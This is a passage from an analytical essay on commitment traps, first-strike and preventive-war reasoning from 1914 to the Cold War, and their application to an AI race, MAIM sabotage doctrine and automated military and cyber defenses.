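Schelling gave the military version in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to decide whether to attack people who will certainly fight. He borrowed the term "last clear chance" from accident law for the moment when only one party can still prevent a collision. A side that binds itself leaves that chance to the other. Chiang Kai-shek did this when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island close to the Communist mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been very hard,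 so they would have had to fight, and the United States would have had little choice but to help.

The tactic works only if the rival learns of the commitment in time and understands it. Otherwise, Schelling wrote, it gives up flexibility needlessly. The German plan to seize Liège was a very bad commitment by that standard, because the General Staff kept it secret and so it could not deter anyone.

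General Yanushkevich's promise to smash his telephone had the same fault. Schelling points out that a negotiator who cannot receive messages has an advantage, because no news from the other side can change his mind, but only if the other side knows he cannot receive them. The Germans knew nothing about the telephone. Yanushkevich was binding the Tsar, who might have wanted to change his mind again.

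### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for leaders to make themselves believed, tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by arranging to be worse off if they back down, for example by making a public vow that voters would be angry to see broken. The house buyer's bet tied his hands in this way. Leaders sink costs by spending money they can't get back whether or not they back down, for example on moving troops.

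In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of cost. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war. This is because a leader with tied hands loses nothing if the rival gives way, but if the rival stands firm, the leader may have to fight over something he would otherwise have let go.

Fearon used mobilization as an example of sinking costs. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that it also ties a state's hands, because a mobilized army is more likely to win. Suppose a province is worth 100 to each of two states and a war would cost each 40. A state with a 30 percent chance of winning expects to gain 30 by fighting, which is less than the cost, so it yields. If it mobilizes until its chances are even, it expects to gain 50, so it fights. The money spent on mobilizing doesn't affect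 this choice, because it is gone whether the state fights or yields.

If both states mobilize until the odds are even, each expects 10 from war after costs and nothing from yielding. Both now prefer war to yielding, though both would do better by dividing the province peacefully. Slantchev's own model is more elaborate, since one state doesn't know how much the other values the territory, but it can have the same result. He also finds, contrary to Fearon, that bluffing is possible.

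### Nuclear threats and Sagan's commitment trap

In *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2000) applied this reasoning to American policy and called the danger a commitment trap. The United States had renounced chemical and biological weapons and wanted to deter other countries from using theirs. In 1996 the defense secretary, William Perry, promised an "absolutely overwhelming" response to a chemical attack and declined to say whether it would be nuclear. Officials called this policy calculated ambiguity.

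Sagan argued that such a threat changes how much a president's reputation would suffer, at home and abroad, if he didn't carry it out. An adversary can estimate beforehand most of what would govern the American response, including the interests at stake and the likely consequences of retaliating. The threat should hardly affect those estimates, since everybody knows that leaders exaggerate in a crisis. It deters because the risk to his reputation makes the president more likely to use nuclear weapons, including in cases where he would otherwise have chosen not to.

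Some invented figures illustrate the tradeoff. If, without a threat, there is a 10 percent chance of a chemical attack and a 10 percent chance that the president would answer one with nuclear weapons, the chance of nuclear use is 1 percent. A threat that halves the chance of an attack to 5 percent but raises the chance of a nuclear answer to 50 percent brings the chance of nuclear use to 2.5 percent. Martin and Sagan (2001) debated the policy in *Correspondence*. Susan Martin defended it, and Sagan framed the question as this same tradeoff, asking whether better deterrence is worth a greater chance of a nuclear response to an attack.

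He thought not, because few chemical attacks would do enough harm to justify a nuclear reply, and the first nuclear strike since 1945 would push other countries to build their own nuclear weapons. He wanted the United States to promise certain and devastating retaliation with conventional weapons instead, though he admitted this would deter somewhat less.

Schelling's best historical case is the Cuban missile crisis. On 4 September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. The wording was vague, but once the missiles were discovered in October he felt bound by it. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers. The warning had also come too late to deter the Kremlin, which had already decided to send the missiles. On 22 October he went further, threatening that a nuclear missile fired from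 Cuba at any country in the hemisphere would bring "a full retaliatory response" upon the Soviet Union. Schelling thought that merely saying this must have made all-out war after a single explosion somewhat more likely.

Kennedy still had choices, though. His staff had drafted a speech announcing an air attack on Cuba, but he gave one announcing a naval blockade instead. His September statements pushed him to do something serious without settling what it would be.

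### Whether ambiguity avoids the trap

Defenders of calculated ambiguity reply that a leader who has made no specific promise is not trapped. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais, whose reply to Sagan appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on No First Use* (2009), could not believe that a president would make such a decision for the sake of reputation. Costlow (2021), in *A Net Assessment of “No First Use” and “Sole Purpose” Nuclear Policies*, adds that an ambiguous policy preserves American leaders' freedom of action and makes an adversary gamble twice, first that the United States will not use nuclear weapons and then that the attack will succeed against conventional forces.

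Sagan had anticipated the objection. A threat is credible only to the extent that others believe the president would feel compelled to carry it out, so a half-commitment should provide about half the deterrence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also noticed that Tertrais relied on reputation elsewhere, when he warned that allies would lose faith in American protection if the policy changed. It is hard to see why the president would care so much less about reputation than Japan does.

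Keeping a threat vague is also difficult. In March 1998 the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction, although that was not American policy. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear arms, called the position "incoherent, not ambiguous".

The first Gulf War is the best evidence that an ambiguous threat can deter an enemy without trapping the leader who makes it. In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush privately ruled out a nuclear response to Iraqi chemical weapons, but his secretary of state, James Baker, deliberately left the Iraqi foreign minister with the impression that one was possible. Iraq did not use chemical weapons in the war, and its former head of military intelligence later claimed that Saddam Hussein had been convinced the Americans would answer with nuclear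 ones. If he was right, the ambiguity deterred Saddam without trapping Bush, because the Iraqis greatly overestimated the chance of a nuclear strike.

Sagan doubts this account. Bush's letter to Saddam of January 1991 also warned him against terrorism and destroying Kuwait's oil installations, but Iraq ordered terrorist attacks and set fire to the oil fields. Even if the bluff worked, Bush and Baker described it in their memoirs, so a later president might have to threaten more plainly to be believed. An ambiguous threat can deter without trapping the state that makes it, but only while the adversary overestimates the risk of retaliation.

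### Two sides that bind at the same time

Both sides can also bind themselves before either has a chance to react. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter in a culture where a signed offer is absolutely binding. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale.

A simple game between two states, A and B, illustrates the problem. Each decides whether to bind itself before seeing what the other has done. If only one binds itself, it wins the dispute and gains 1, while the other yields and loses 1. If neither binds itself, both get 0. If both do, they go to war and each loses 10. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

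| | B does not bind | B binds |
|---|---|---|
| A does not bind | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A binds | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Let *p* be the chance that B binds. If A binds, it gets 1 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, an average of 1 − 11*p*. If A does not bind, its average is −*p*. The two averages are equal when *p* = 1/10. Binding is better for A below that value and worse above it.

The same holds for B. If each side binds 10 percent of the time, neither can do better by changing its own behavior, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Both sides bind in 1 percent of cases (10 percent of 10 percent), and war follows.

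The game has two other equilibria, in which one particular side always binds itself and the other always yields. These are peaceful but require both sides to know in advance which will bind itself, and the game is dangerous when neither knows. They might know, for instance, because one letter reliably arrives first.

Each side loses 0.1 on average, because the gains from winning and the losses from yielding cancel out, leaving a 1 percent chance of losing 10. Both would do better if neither could bind itself. The advantage Schelling described goes to whoever binds first, and it disappears when both sides try to bind at the same time.

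If each side would lose 3 in a war instead of 10, the equation becomes 1 − 4*p* = −*p*, so each side binds itself a third of the time and war breaks out in one case in nine, or 11 percent. If the leaders on both sides believe they would lose 3 but would really lose 10, they still fight 11 percent of the time, and each side loses about 1.1 on average, which is slightly worse than giving in every time.

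### Adding a way out

A chance of release after both sides have bound themselves can make war more likely. In the earlier example, war means a loss of 10 for each side. If there is a one-half chance that a mediator finds a formula that releases both, with a result of 0 for each, the average loss from a clash falls to 5. By the same calculation, each side now binds itself 20 percent of the time instead of 10. Both bind themselves in 4 percent of cases, and half of those end in war, so the risk of war doubles from 1 percent to 2 percent.

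| Chance of release after both bind | Chance that each side binds | Chance of war | Average result for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | −0.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 2% | −0.2 |
| 80% | 50% | 5% | −0.5 |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | −1 |
| 99% | 100% | 1% | −0.1 |

The possibility of release from a commitment makes each clash less harmful, but it also makes binding oneself more attractive, and the second effect is stronger over most of the range of probabilities. Once release is 90 percent likely, both sides bind themselves every time. Release must then become 99 percent likely just to bring the risk of war back to where it started.

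All this assumes that both sides count on the way out. If they don't, they each still bind themselves 10 percent of the time, and an even chance of release cuts the risk of war from 1 percent to half of 1 percent. A way out therefore does the most good when nobody planned on it, unlike a commitment, which has to be visible to do any good.

Who can release a party from its commitment also matters. In the game, release comes only after both sides have bound themselves, so binding oneself against an unbound rival still gives an advantage. The house seller has a better remedy, because he can offer the holder of the bet a small sum to release the buyer and warn that he will otherwise sell at $16,000, leaving the holder with nothing. If the buyer expects this, he has little reason to make the bet.

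States may be able to do something similar. *Untying Hands* (2021) reports experiments in which one side could use a counterthreat, reassurance, or an appeal to norms to reduce public disapproval of a rival leader for backing down. A leader who expects a rival to do this gains less from making vows.

### What counts as a trap

More exactly, a party is in a commitment trap when continuing with a plan would leave it worse off than stopping for free, but by less than the exit cost, so it continues. If continuing would leave it worse off by more than the exit cost, it accepts that cost and stops. A party that would continue even if stopping were free is not trapped, however high its exit cost, and if Copeland is right, this was Germany's position. Premise 2 is therefore true only for commitments that meet this definition.

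Such traps differ from the sunk-cost fallacy, though people often confuse the two. In the sunk-cost fallacy, someone carries on with a bad project because of what they have already spent, which is a mistake because the money is gone either way. In a trap, carrying on is sensible because stopping would bring a further loss. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a new leader who neither knows nor cares what has been spent. That leader would drop the bad project but would still be caught in the trap.

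Technological lock-in also differs from a trap, which in the sense used here ends in a particular action, such as an attack. Russia's railways use a wider gauge than Germany's, which makes it awkward to run trains across the frontier, and nobody is likely to rebuild them. Lock-in of this kind can last for generations without forcing anyone to do anything drastic, though it can help create a trap by making it harder to back out.

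In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes for its own safety make its neighbors feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Uncertainty about the other side's intentions drives this cycle, and fear of surprise attack is its sharpest form. The states need not have committed to anything, and each may be free to stop at any time but afraid to. A state can fall into a commitment trap, by contrast, even without a neighbor to fear.

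The most confusing term is Fearon's "commitment problem", from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), because it means nearly the opposite of a trap. It arises when two states could agree on a settlement that both prefer to war, but one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. The Tsar's offer of 31 July 1914 to keep his mobilized armies waiting had this weakness. He may well have meant it, but he could not guarantee that he would still mean it a week later, when those armies would be much stronger. Germany faced this commitment problem with Russia and also had a binding war plan of its own. A more binding Russian promise would have helped, and so would a less binding German plan.

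### Three tests for a commitment

It matters whether a commitment becomes harder or easier to reverse over time. The Tsar's commitment to mobilize became much harder to reverse between 29 and 31 July. When reversal becomes harder this quickly, the real decision comes before it does, and a leader who waits to see how things develop has in effect already chosen. By contrast, a contract that is running out becomes easier to leave with delay.

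The kind of cost matters too. Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds two kinds to Fearon's pair. Installment costs fall due in the future, like the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. Closing the base usually saves that money, unless dismantling it costs more than keeping it. Reducible costs work like a deposit that a party pays at the start, can recover by following through, and loses by quitting.

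A purely sunk cost adds nothing to the exit cost, but what the money bought may still change the owner's later choices. Mobilization does this, and a finished factory or data center can. In Quek's experiments, sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a threat more credible only when they were high, though small reducible costs also helped. A leader who wants to be believed therefore has a reason to choose large commitments, and with tied hands, a large commitment also has a large exit cost.

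Another test is who can authorize a stop, and whether that person would know enough and could act soon enough. Schelling's buyer might be an agent whose board cannot meet for several months. In April 1990 Saddam Hussein said that his air-base and missile commanders had orders to fire chemical weapons at Israel if an atomic bomb struck an Iraqi city and they heard nothing from their superiors. In January 1991, American bombs blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra, causing an explosion so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. An Iraqi officer with Saddam's orders and a dead telephone line could have wondered the same thing and been unable to ask anyone.

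The last test is whether the commitment interlocks with a rival's. In the game, each side's choice has no effect on whether the other binds, which keeps the risk of war at 1 percent. Suppose instead that whenever one side binds, the other's plans start automatically. If both sides know this, neither has a reason to bind, because binding always means war. If neither knows, each still binds 10 percent of the time, and the risk that at least one does, and so starts a war, is 19 percent. Interlock is most dangerous to leaders who do not know about it, as Bethmann Hollweg did not know about Liège.

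## Crisis stability: attacking first and attacking before the balance shifts

A government that wants nothing from its neighbor may still attack if it believes the neighbor is about to attack. Schelling illustrated this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be glad for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Premise 3 relies on this fear, together with interlock, to connect a trapped government to a war.

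### When fear makes an attack worthwhile

Suppose a state loses 20 if it strikes first, 60 if the other side strikes first, and nothing if neither strikes. If the state puts the chance of an attack by the other side at *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 60*p*. Its loss from striking is 20, whatever the other side intended. The state therefore does better to strike when 60*p* is more than 20, which means when *p* is above one third.

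If the harm from suffering the first strike is only 25, the state should wait until the chance of an attack passes 20/25, or 80 percent. Each side can then wait out a scare that would previously have made it attack, even though neither has become more peaceful. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines for this reason. An enemy that cannot find the submarines gains little by attacking first, and their owner loses less if it is struck before it can attack.

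A chance of attack below the one-third threshold can still rise above it, because the other side is making the same calculation. Suppose each leader's loss from striking first is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 30, and the rival doesn't know the figure. A leader who sees a 30 percent chance of attack expects to lose 18 by waiting, so he strikes if his loss from striking first is below 18, as it is for 40 percent of leaders. His rival can work this out and now sees a 40 percent chance of attack, which makes still more leaders willing to strike.

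| Cost of suffering the first strike | Chance of attack that each side assumes at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 30% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 75% | 44% | 5% |

When the victim of a first strike loses 60, fears of attack fade if they start below 25 percent, and if they start above it they grow until both sides are certain of war. When the victim loses only 25, the fears fade even if both sides start out certain. Real leaders seldom reason through so many rounds, and a reassuring telegram can interrupt the process, as the Kaiser's to the Tsar briefly did. Still, leaders with the same intentions can end up at peace or at war depending on how vulnerable their forces are.

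### The cult of the offensive

European soldiers in 1914 believed that going first gave a large advantage. Van Evera argues that they were wrong and that the mistake was a principal cause of the war. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defense stronger, as several recent wars, from the American Civil War to the Russo-Japanese War, had shown. Yet every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine between 1892 and 1913, and the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, expected the war to be a "brief storm".

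Some of the reasoning behind this was very bad. The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove mathematically that better guns favored the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, he said, the attackers have an advantage of 1,000 bullets a minute. At ten shots a minute each, the advantage grows to 10,000. Foch didn't account for the cover defenders have in a trench while attackers cross an open field.

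Van Evera lists several ways in which belief in the offensive makes war more likely. States pursue more aggressive policies because conquest looks easy and security looks scarce. The reward for moving first also grows, because a small advantage in numbers seems enough to decide which side overruns the other. In his account, that reward depends on how secretly a state can mobilize or attack, how far doing so would shift the ratio of forces, and how much territory the shift would let it take or hold. If any of these is zero, the state gains nothing by moving first. The measures that Russia began in secret on 25 July look sensible by this reasoning.

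He also counts a war as preemptive if leaders mobilized early because they thought mobilizing first gave them an advantage, even if they saw none in shooting first. By that definition, Russia's mobilization and the German attack on Liège were both preemptive. His theory therefore fits 1914 well, but partly because his definition is broad.

One objection is that there were sound political reasons for offensive plans. In *1914 Revisited* (1986), Sagan argued that the alliances required them. If Russia had planned only to defend its frontier, Germany could have taken its time defeating France and then turned east, so France needed Russia to attack. Generals might therefore have planned the same offensives even if they fully understood how machine guns favored defenders.

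Keir Lieber went further in *The New History of World War I* (2007), using German military records that became available after the Cold War. He argued that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, preemption explains much less. If both losses in the example rise by 100, to 120 for striking first and 160 for being struck first, the gap between them is still 40, but the threshold rises from one third to three quarters. A leader who expects a catastrophe whoever strikes first must therefore be much surer that an attack is coming before striking first makes sense. Moltke sounds like such a leader in his gloomy predictions, though Bethmann Hollweg's phrase "brief storm" suggests that he expected a short war.

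### How rare preemptive wars are

Reciprocal fear seems to have caused few wars. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined a standard list of nearly seventy interstate wars since 1816 and found three that began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967.

Reiter's explanation is mostly political. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and can lose allies and support at home. On the morning of 6 October 1973, the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack but refused to let her air force strike first because she feared losing American help. France held its troops back from the border in 1914 for a similar reason.

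Reiter's count is strong evidence that crises do not routinely lead to war because each side fears the other. It is weaker evidence about any particular crisis, since it covers wars and leaves out the crises that nearly became wars. Leaders may also take more care when they know that a crisis could easily become a war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, make this point about the Cold War, when no proxy conflict grew into a war between the great powers. They credit crisis management, which sometimes barely succeeded and relied partly on leaders having hours to decide.

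The First World War is also the most doubtful of Reiter's three cases. Russia had not decided to attack Germany in the last days of July 1914, and the Germans who wanted war that summer were mostly worried about a later threat.

### Germany's fear of 1917

A preventive war is one a state starts because it expects the balance of power to turn against it and would rather fight now than later. German leaders expected Russia's new railways and larger army to be ready by about 1917. Jagow later recalled that in the spring of 1914 Moltke had urged him to pursue a preventive war while Germany could still come through one reasonably well.

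Bethmann Hollweg came close to confirming the motive. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, quotes the former chancellor telling the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann in February 1918, "Lord yes, in a certain sense it was a preventive war." He said the generals had told him "today war is still possible without defeat, but not in two years". He thought only an understanding with Britain could have prevented the war. In 1919 he wrote to Jagow that the policy bordered on preventive war, but denied that Germany had encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia.

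The remark is good evidence, though not a plain confession. Haussmann wrote it down, Bethmann Hollweg made it after more than three years of war, and blaming the generals was convenient for him. But Germany's official position was that it had fought in self-defense, so he gained little by contradicting it. Jarausch concludes that the chancellor took a calculated risk, partly because he thought Germany's chances would only get worse.

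Gerhard Ritter, Egmont Zechlin and most other West German historians of their generation denied the motive and called the war defensive. In the debate in Jervis and colleagues, Schuker objects instead that Germany had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed, and that a war against a vague threat at some indefinite date should not be called preventive. His argument seems to me to be about whether the fear was justified, not whether Germans felt it. Robert Jervis, who introduced the debate, did not think the fear looked unreasonable.

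Trachtenberg accepts that Germany's war was preventive, but finds similar thinking in France and Russia. If all three governments thought this way, he argues, the motive cannot make Germany mainly responsible. Copeland answers that France and Russia mobilized because they expected a war within days, not because they feared decline. Schuker adds that in those countries preventive thinking was largely confined to soldiers, who had little political power. Trachtenberg's argument is especially weak for Russia, because ministers who were waiting for Russia to rearm had good reason to postpone a war.

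If the war was mainly preventive, the railway timetables mattered more because Berlin used them to judge how the military balance would shift than because they were rigid. A government that would rather fight now than later is not in a commitment trap. In that case, the closest parallel in AI is the fear that a rival will gain an advantage, which can arise without a long contract or an automated weapon.

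### Preventive attack and advanced AI

The earlier calculation needs only one addition to cover prevention. Suppose that attacking now means a loss of 20, that a rival's future dominance would mean a loss of 60, and that *q* is the chance of this dominance if nobody interferes. Let *s* be the chance that an attack prevents it. Attacking reduces the expected future loss by 60 × *s* × *q*, so it is worthwhile only if *s* × *q* is more than one third.

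The value of *q* depends on several guesses. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a rival of the United States may doubt that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. If the rival considers each of these claims 70 percent likely, given the ones before it, *q* is about 34 percent. An attack would then barely be worthwhile even if it were certain to work. If it had a 70 percent chance of working, the product of the two probabilities would be 24 percent and the rival should hold back.

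The result depends heavily on how bad the rival thinks dominance would be. If the loss is 200 instead of 60, the threshold falls to 10 percent and the same rival should attack. If the loss is still 200 but an attack risks nuclear retaliation, so that the harm from attacking is 100 instead of 20, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied this problem in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, focusing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most mental tasks. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, their framework considers the expected shift in power, how well different kinds of attack would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. The risk of preventive attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to quickly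 bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect whoever gets it first to stay ahead.

The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. This resembles 1914 more closely than the usual picture of a desperate country that has fallen behind, because Germany had the strongest army in Europe and feared losing its lead.

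*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in a series of RAND exercises, participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Participants faced no real consequences for their advice, so this is weak evidence of what a president would do. But Clark sees an awkward implication for anyone who briefs governments on AI, since convincing leaders that the technology is immensely powerful may also make them readier to attack.

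### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this danger could be a source of stability. According to the paper, no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain that control, and so would not try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

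A state would begin with covert sabotage, such as having spies or hackers spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. If that failed, it could attack a data center's power supply or cooling more openly, and as a last resort it could bomb the building. The strategy recommends that states agree on this order of escalation in advance and build data centers away from cities, so that an attack on one need not kill many civilians.

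According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such an arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can sabotage it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry that if AI projects became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

To discourage preventive attack, RAND's Burdette and Demelash want data centers dispersed, hardened and duplicated, so that an attacker could not expect to stop AGI by destroying a few of them. In the calculation above, this lowers *s* and makes an attack less attractive. But MAIM works only if *s* stays high, because the threat of sabotage deters only states that can be sabotaged. A country therefore cannot follow both pieces of advice. A government that started hardening its data centers under MAIM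 might even provoke the attack it feared, because its rival would have a reason to act before the work was finished.

Michael Mazarr of RAND rejects MAIM altogether. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that it reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. In his account, mutual destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first and both could retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stand ready to strike first. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) had already warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's research so intensely that it would be prone to misread what it saw.

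MAIM still has merit, because it does not assume that rivals trust each other and because a damaged training run is a much smaller provocation than a bombed city. Its weakness is the one Sagan found in nuclear threats. A government that has publicly promised to stop a rival's project may feel obliged to act on evidence it would otherwise have considered too weak.

### Whether anyone could see a lead coming

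The Germans could count Russian railway lines, and their agents could watch troop trains. AI capabilities are much harder to assess. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that even professional measurements of AI systems are imprecise, and that two governments could easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Both might then enter a war expecting to win. A state might also have suffered a cyberattack without noticing it.

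Satellite images of large data centers give outsiders some idea of a country's computing power, but reveal much less about what the computers are doing or how good the resulting model is. There is also no agreed point at which a project becomes intolerable. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single step would seem worth a war. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI systems may already be speeding up their own development in an early form, because coding agents do so much of the engineering. If so, one of the more obvious warning signs has appeared gradually and without provoking an attack.

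Outsiders may also see a state project where there is none. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival that reads company announcements this way will see a more coordinated American effort than exists.

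Scholars disagree about whether uncertainty of this kind is dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps thinks the risk of miscalculation is greatest in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed is the problem, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Patell and Guest argue that doubt about an American lead makes preventive war less tempting. This holds for a rival that would otherwise be nearly certain of disaster, but new doubt can only make a previously unworried rival think the danger is greater.

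### How long a lead would last, and whether force could end it

A temporary lead gives much less reason for war than a permanent one. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early gains that competitors soon match from advantages that reinforce themselves. AI could produce a self-reinforcing advantage if a better model helped its owner build the next one faster than rivals could copy it. Rendall and colleagues discuss some analysts who expect espionage to wipe out any lead fairly quickly.

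Fearon, in his paper for Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a lasting lead would be worth less than people fear. To dominate a nuclear power, a country would have to destroy almost all of its weapons in one attack or shoot down nearly everything launched in reply. It could never test this realistically, and the other side could use decoys, move its missiles at random or find other ways to deliver a bomb. New weapons would also take time to manufacture, even if an advanced AI designed them. If he is right, a state with secure nuclear forces has less to lose from a rival's AGI and can tolerate it, as in the earlier example, where the loss from being struck first fell from 60 to 25.

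Fearon's argument is persuasive about invasion and conquest, but less reassuring about attacks motivated by fear, because governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller's paper in the same collection points out that a disarming strike may be impossible, but a government that believes it is possible could still attack to prevent one.

It is just as doubtful whether an attack would work. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks are feasible but may only delay a project. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons program. The raid did not start a war, and Reiter's count of wars leaves out many such uses of force. An attack on an AI project could be smaller still, and Mueller notes that a government might be unable to prove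 who had carried it out. That makes sabotage harder to deter by threatening retaliation.

### Promises of restraint and what governments have said

The country in the lead could try to reassure the others. Patell and Guest propose that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten any country's survival. They admit that such a promise is hard to make believable. An aggressive government would make the same promise and break it once it was strong enough, and the gain might be so large that no ordinary penalty would deter it. Even a sincere government could be replaced, or change its mind once it had the power. The Tsar's offer to keep his armies waiting had the same flaw. Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to break its word, though the most effective of these depend on technology that does not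 exist yet.

Another approach relies less on promises and more on being able to survive a rival's success. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making American AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing defenses against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is similar but adds formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI projects.

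Public statements so far have been more about winning than about attacking. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's remark of September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Taken literally, the remark expresses the belief that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous, that the first mover gains a decisive advantage, though a slogan is poor evidence of what a government would do.

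Mazarr sees no sign that the American or Chinese government is considering a preventive attack. American officials assume that their country is ahead and will stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case bombing their data centers would destroy the research it hoped to steal.

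## Automated defenses and delegated response

A preventive attack on a rival's AI project would begin with an order from a head of government, who might think about it for weeks. Some weapons already fire without such an order, under rules set beforehand. Saddam Hussein's instructions to his missile commanders in 1990 delegated a response in this way without a computer. Automation can cut the time for reconsidering from hours to seconds, so if military AI contains commitments like those of 1914, as premise 4 requires, automated and delegated responses are the most likely place to find them.

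### From sensor to shot

Many American warships carry the Close-In Weapon System, a rapid-firing gun that shoots at missiles and aircraft just before they reach the ship. Its radar detects an object, and a computer classifies it as a threat or not, mainly from its speed and course. A preset rule determines which threats the gun fires at. *The Machine Beneath*, by three American officers (Price, Walker and Wiley 2018), explains that in automatic mode the gun engages whatever it detects as a target, friend or enemy. The human decision comes earlier, when someone on board switches the gun to automatic.

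Suppose a missile flying at 300 meters a second comes over the horizon 24 kilometers away. It will arrive in 80 seconds. If the computer needs 10 seconds to classify it and the gun must start firing 5 seconds before impact, a sailor has 65 seconds to forbid the shot. If the radar detects the missile only at 6 kilometers, the sailor has 5 seconds.

Military writers describe the human role by its place in a "loop". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) sets out Human Rights Watch's definitions, in which a person "in the loop" selects and engages the targets, while a person "on the loop" supervises a machine that does so and can override it. People are "out of the loop" when nobody can override the machine. A sailor with 65 seconds to respond is on the loop, but one with 5 seconds has too little time to supervise the machine in practice.

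Other American weapons work similarly. A system that protects army bases from rockets and mortar shells uses radar and acoustic sensors to confirm an incoming round in a fraction of a second, checks that no friendly aircraft is in the line of fire, and can then fire without human approval. A person must launch the Mk 48 torpedo, but if it encounters a ship other than the intended target inside its search area, it will home in on that ship.

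These systems make mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. But when such a system works properly, it destroys only an incoming weapon, which gives the enemy little new reason to escalate.

### Cyber defense

Software that protects a computer network goes through the same steps in milliseconds. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, argues that defenders have no choice but to automate, because attackers' programs run at machine speed and a defense that waits for a person will lose.

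Most automated cyber defense resembles the ship's gun. It blocks a connection or isolates an infected machine without harming anyone abroad. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked American intelligence files, said that the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could go further and automatically strike back at an attacker's computers. The agency has never confirmed this. Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through computers in other countries, so an automatic reply could hit a bystander. A computer can recognize an intrusion almost at once, but analysts can take weeks to work out who is behind it.

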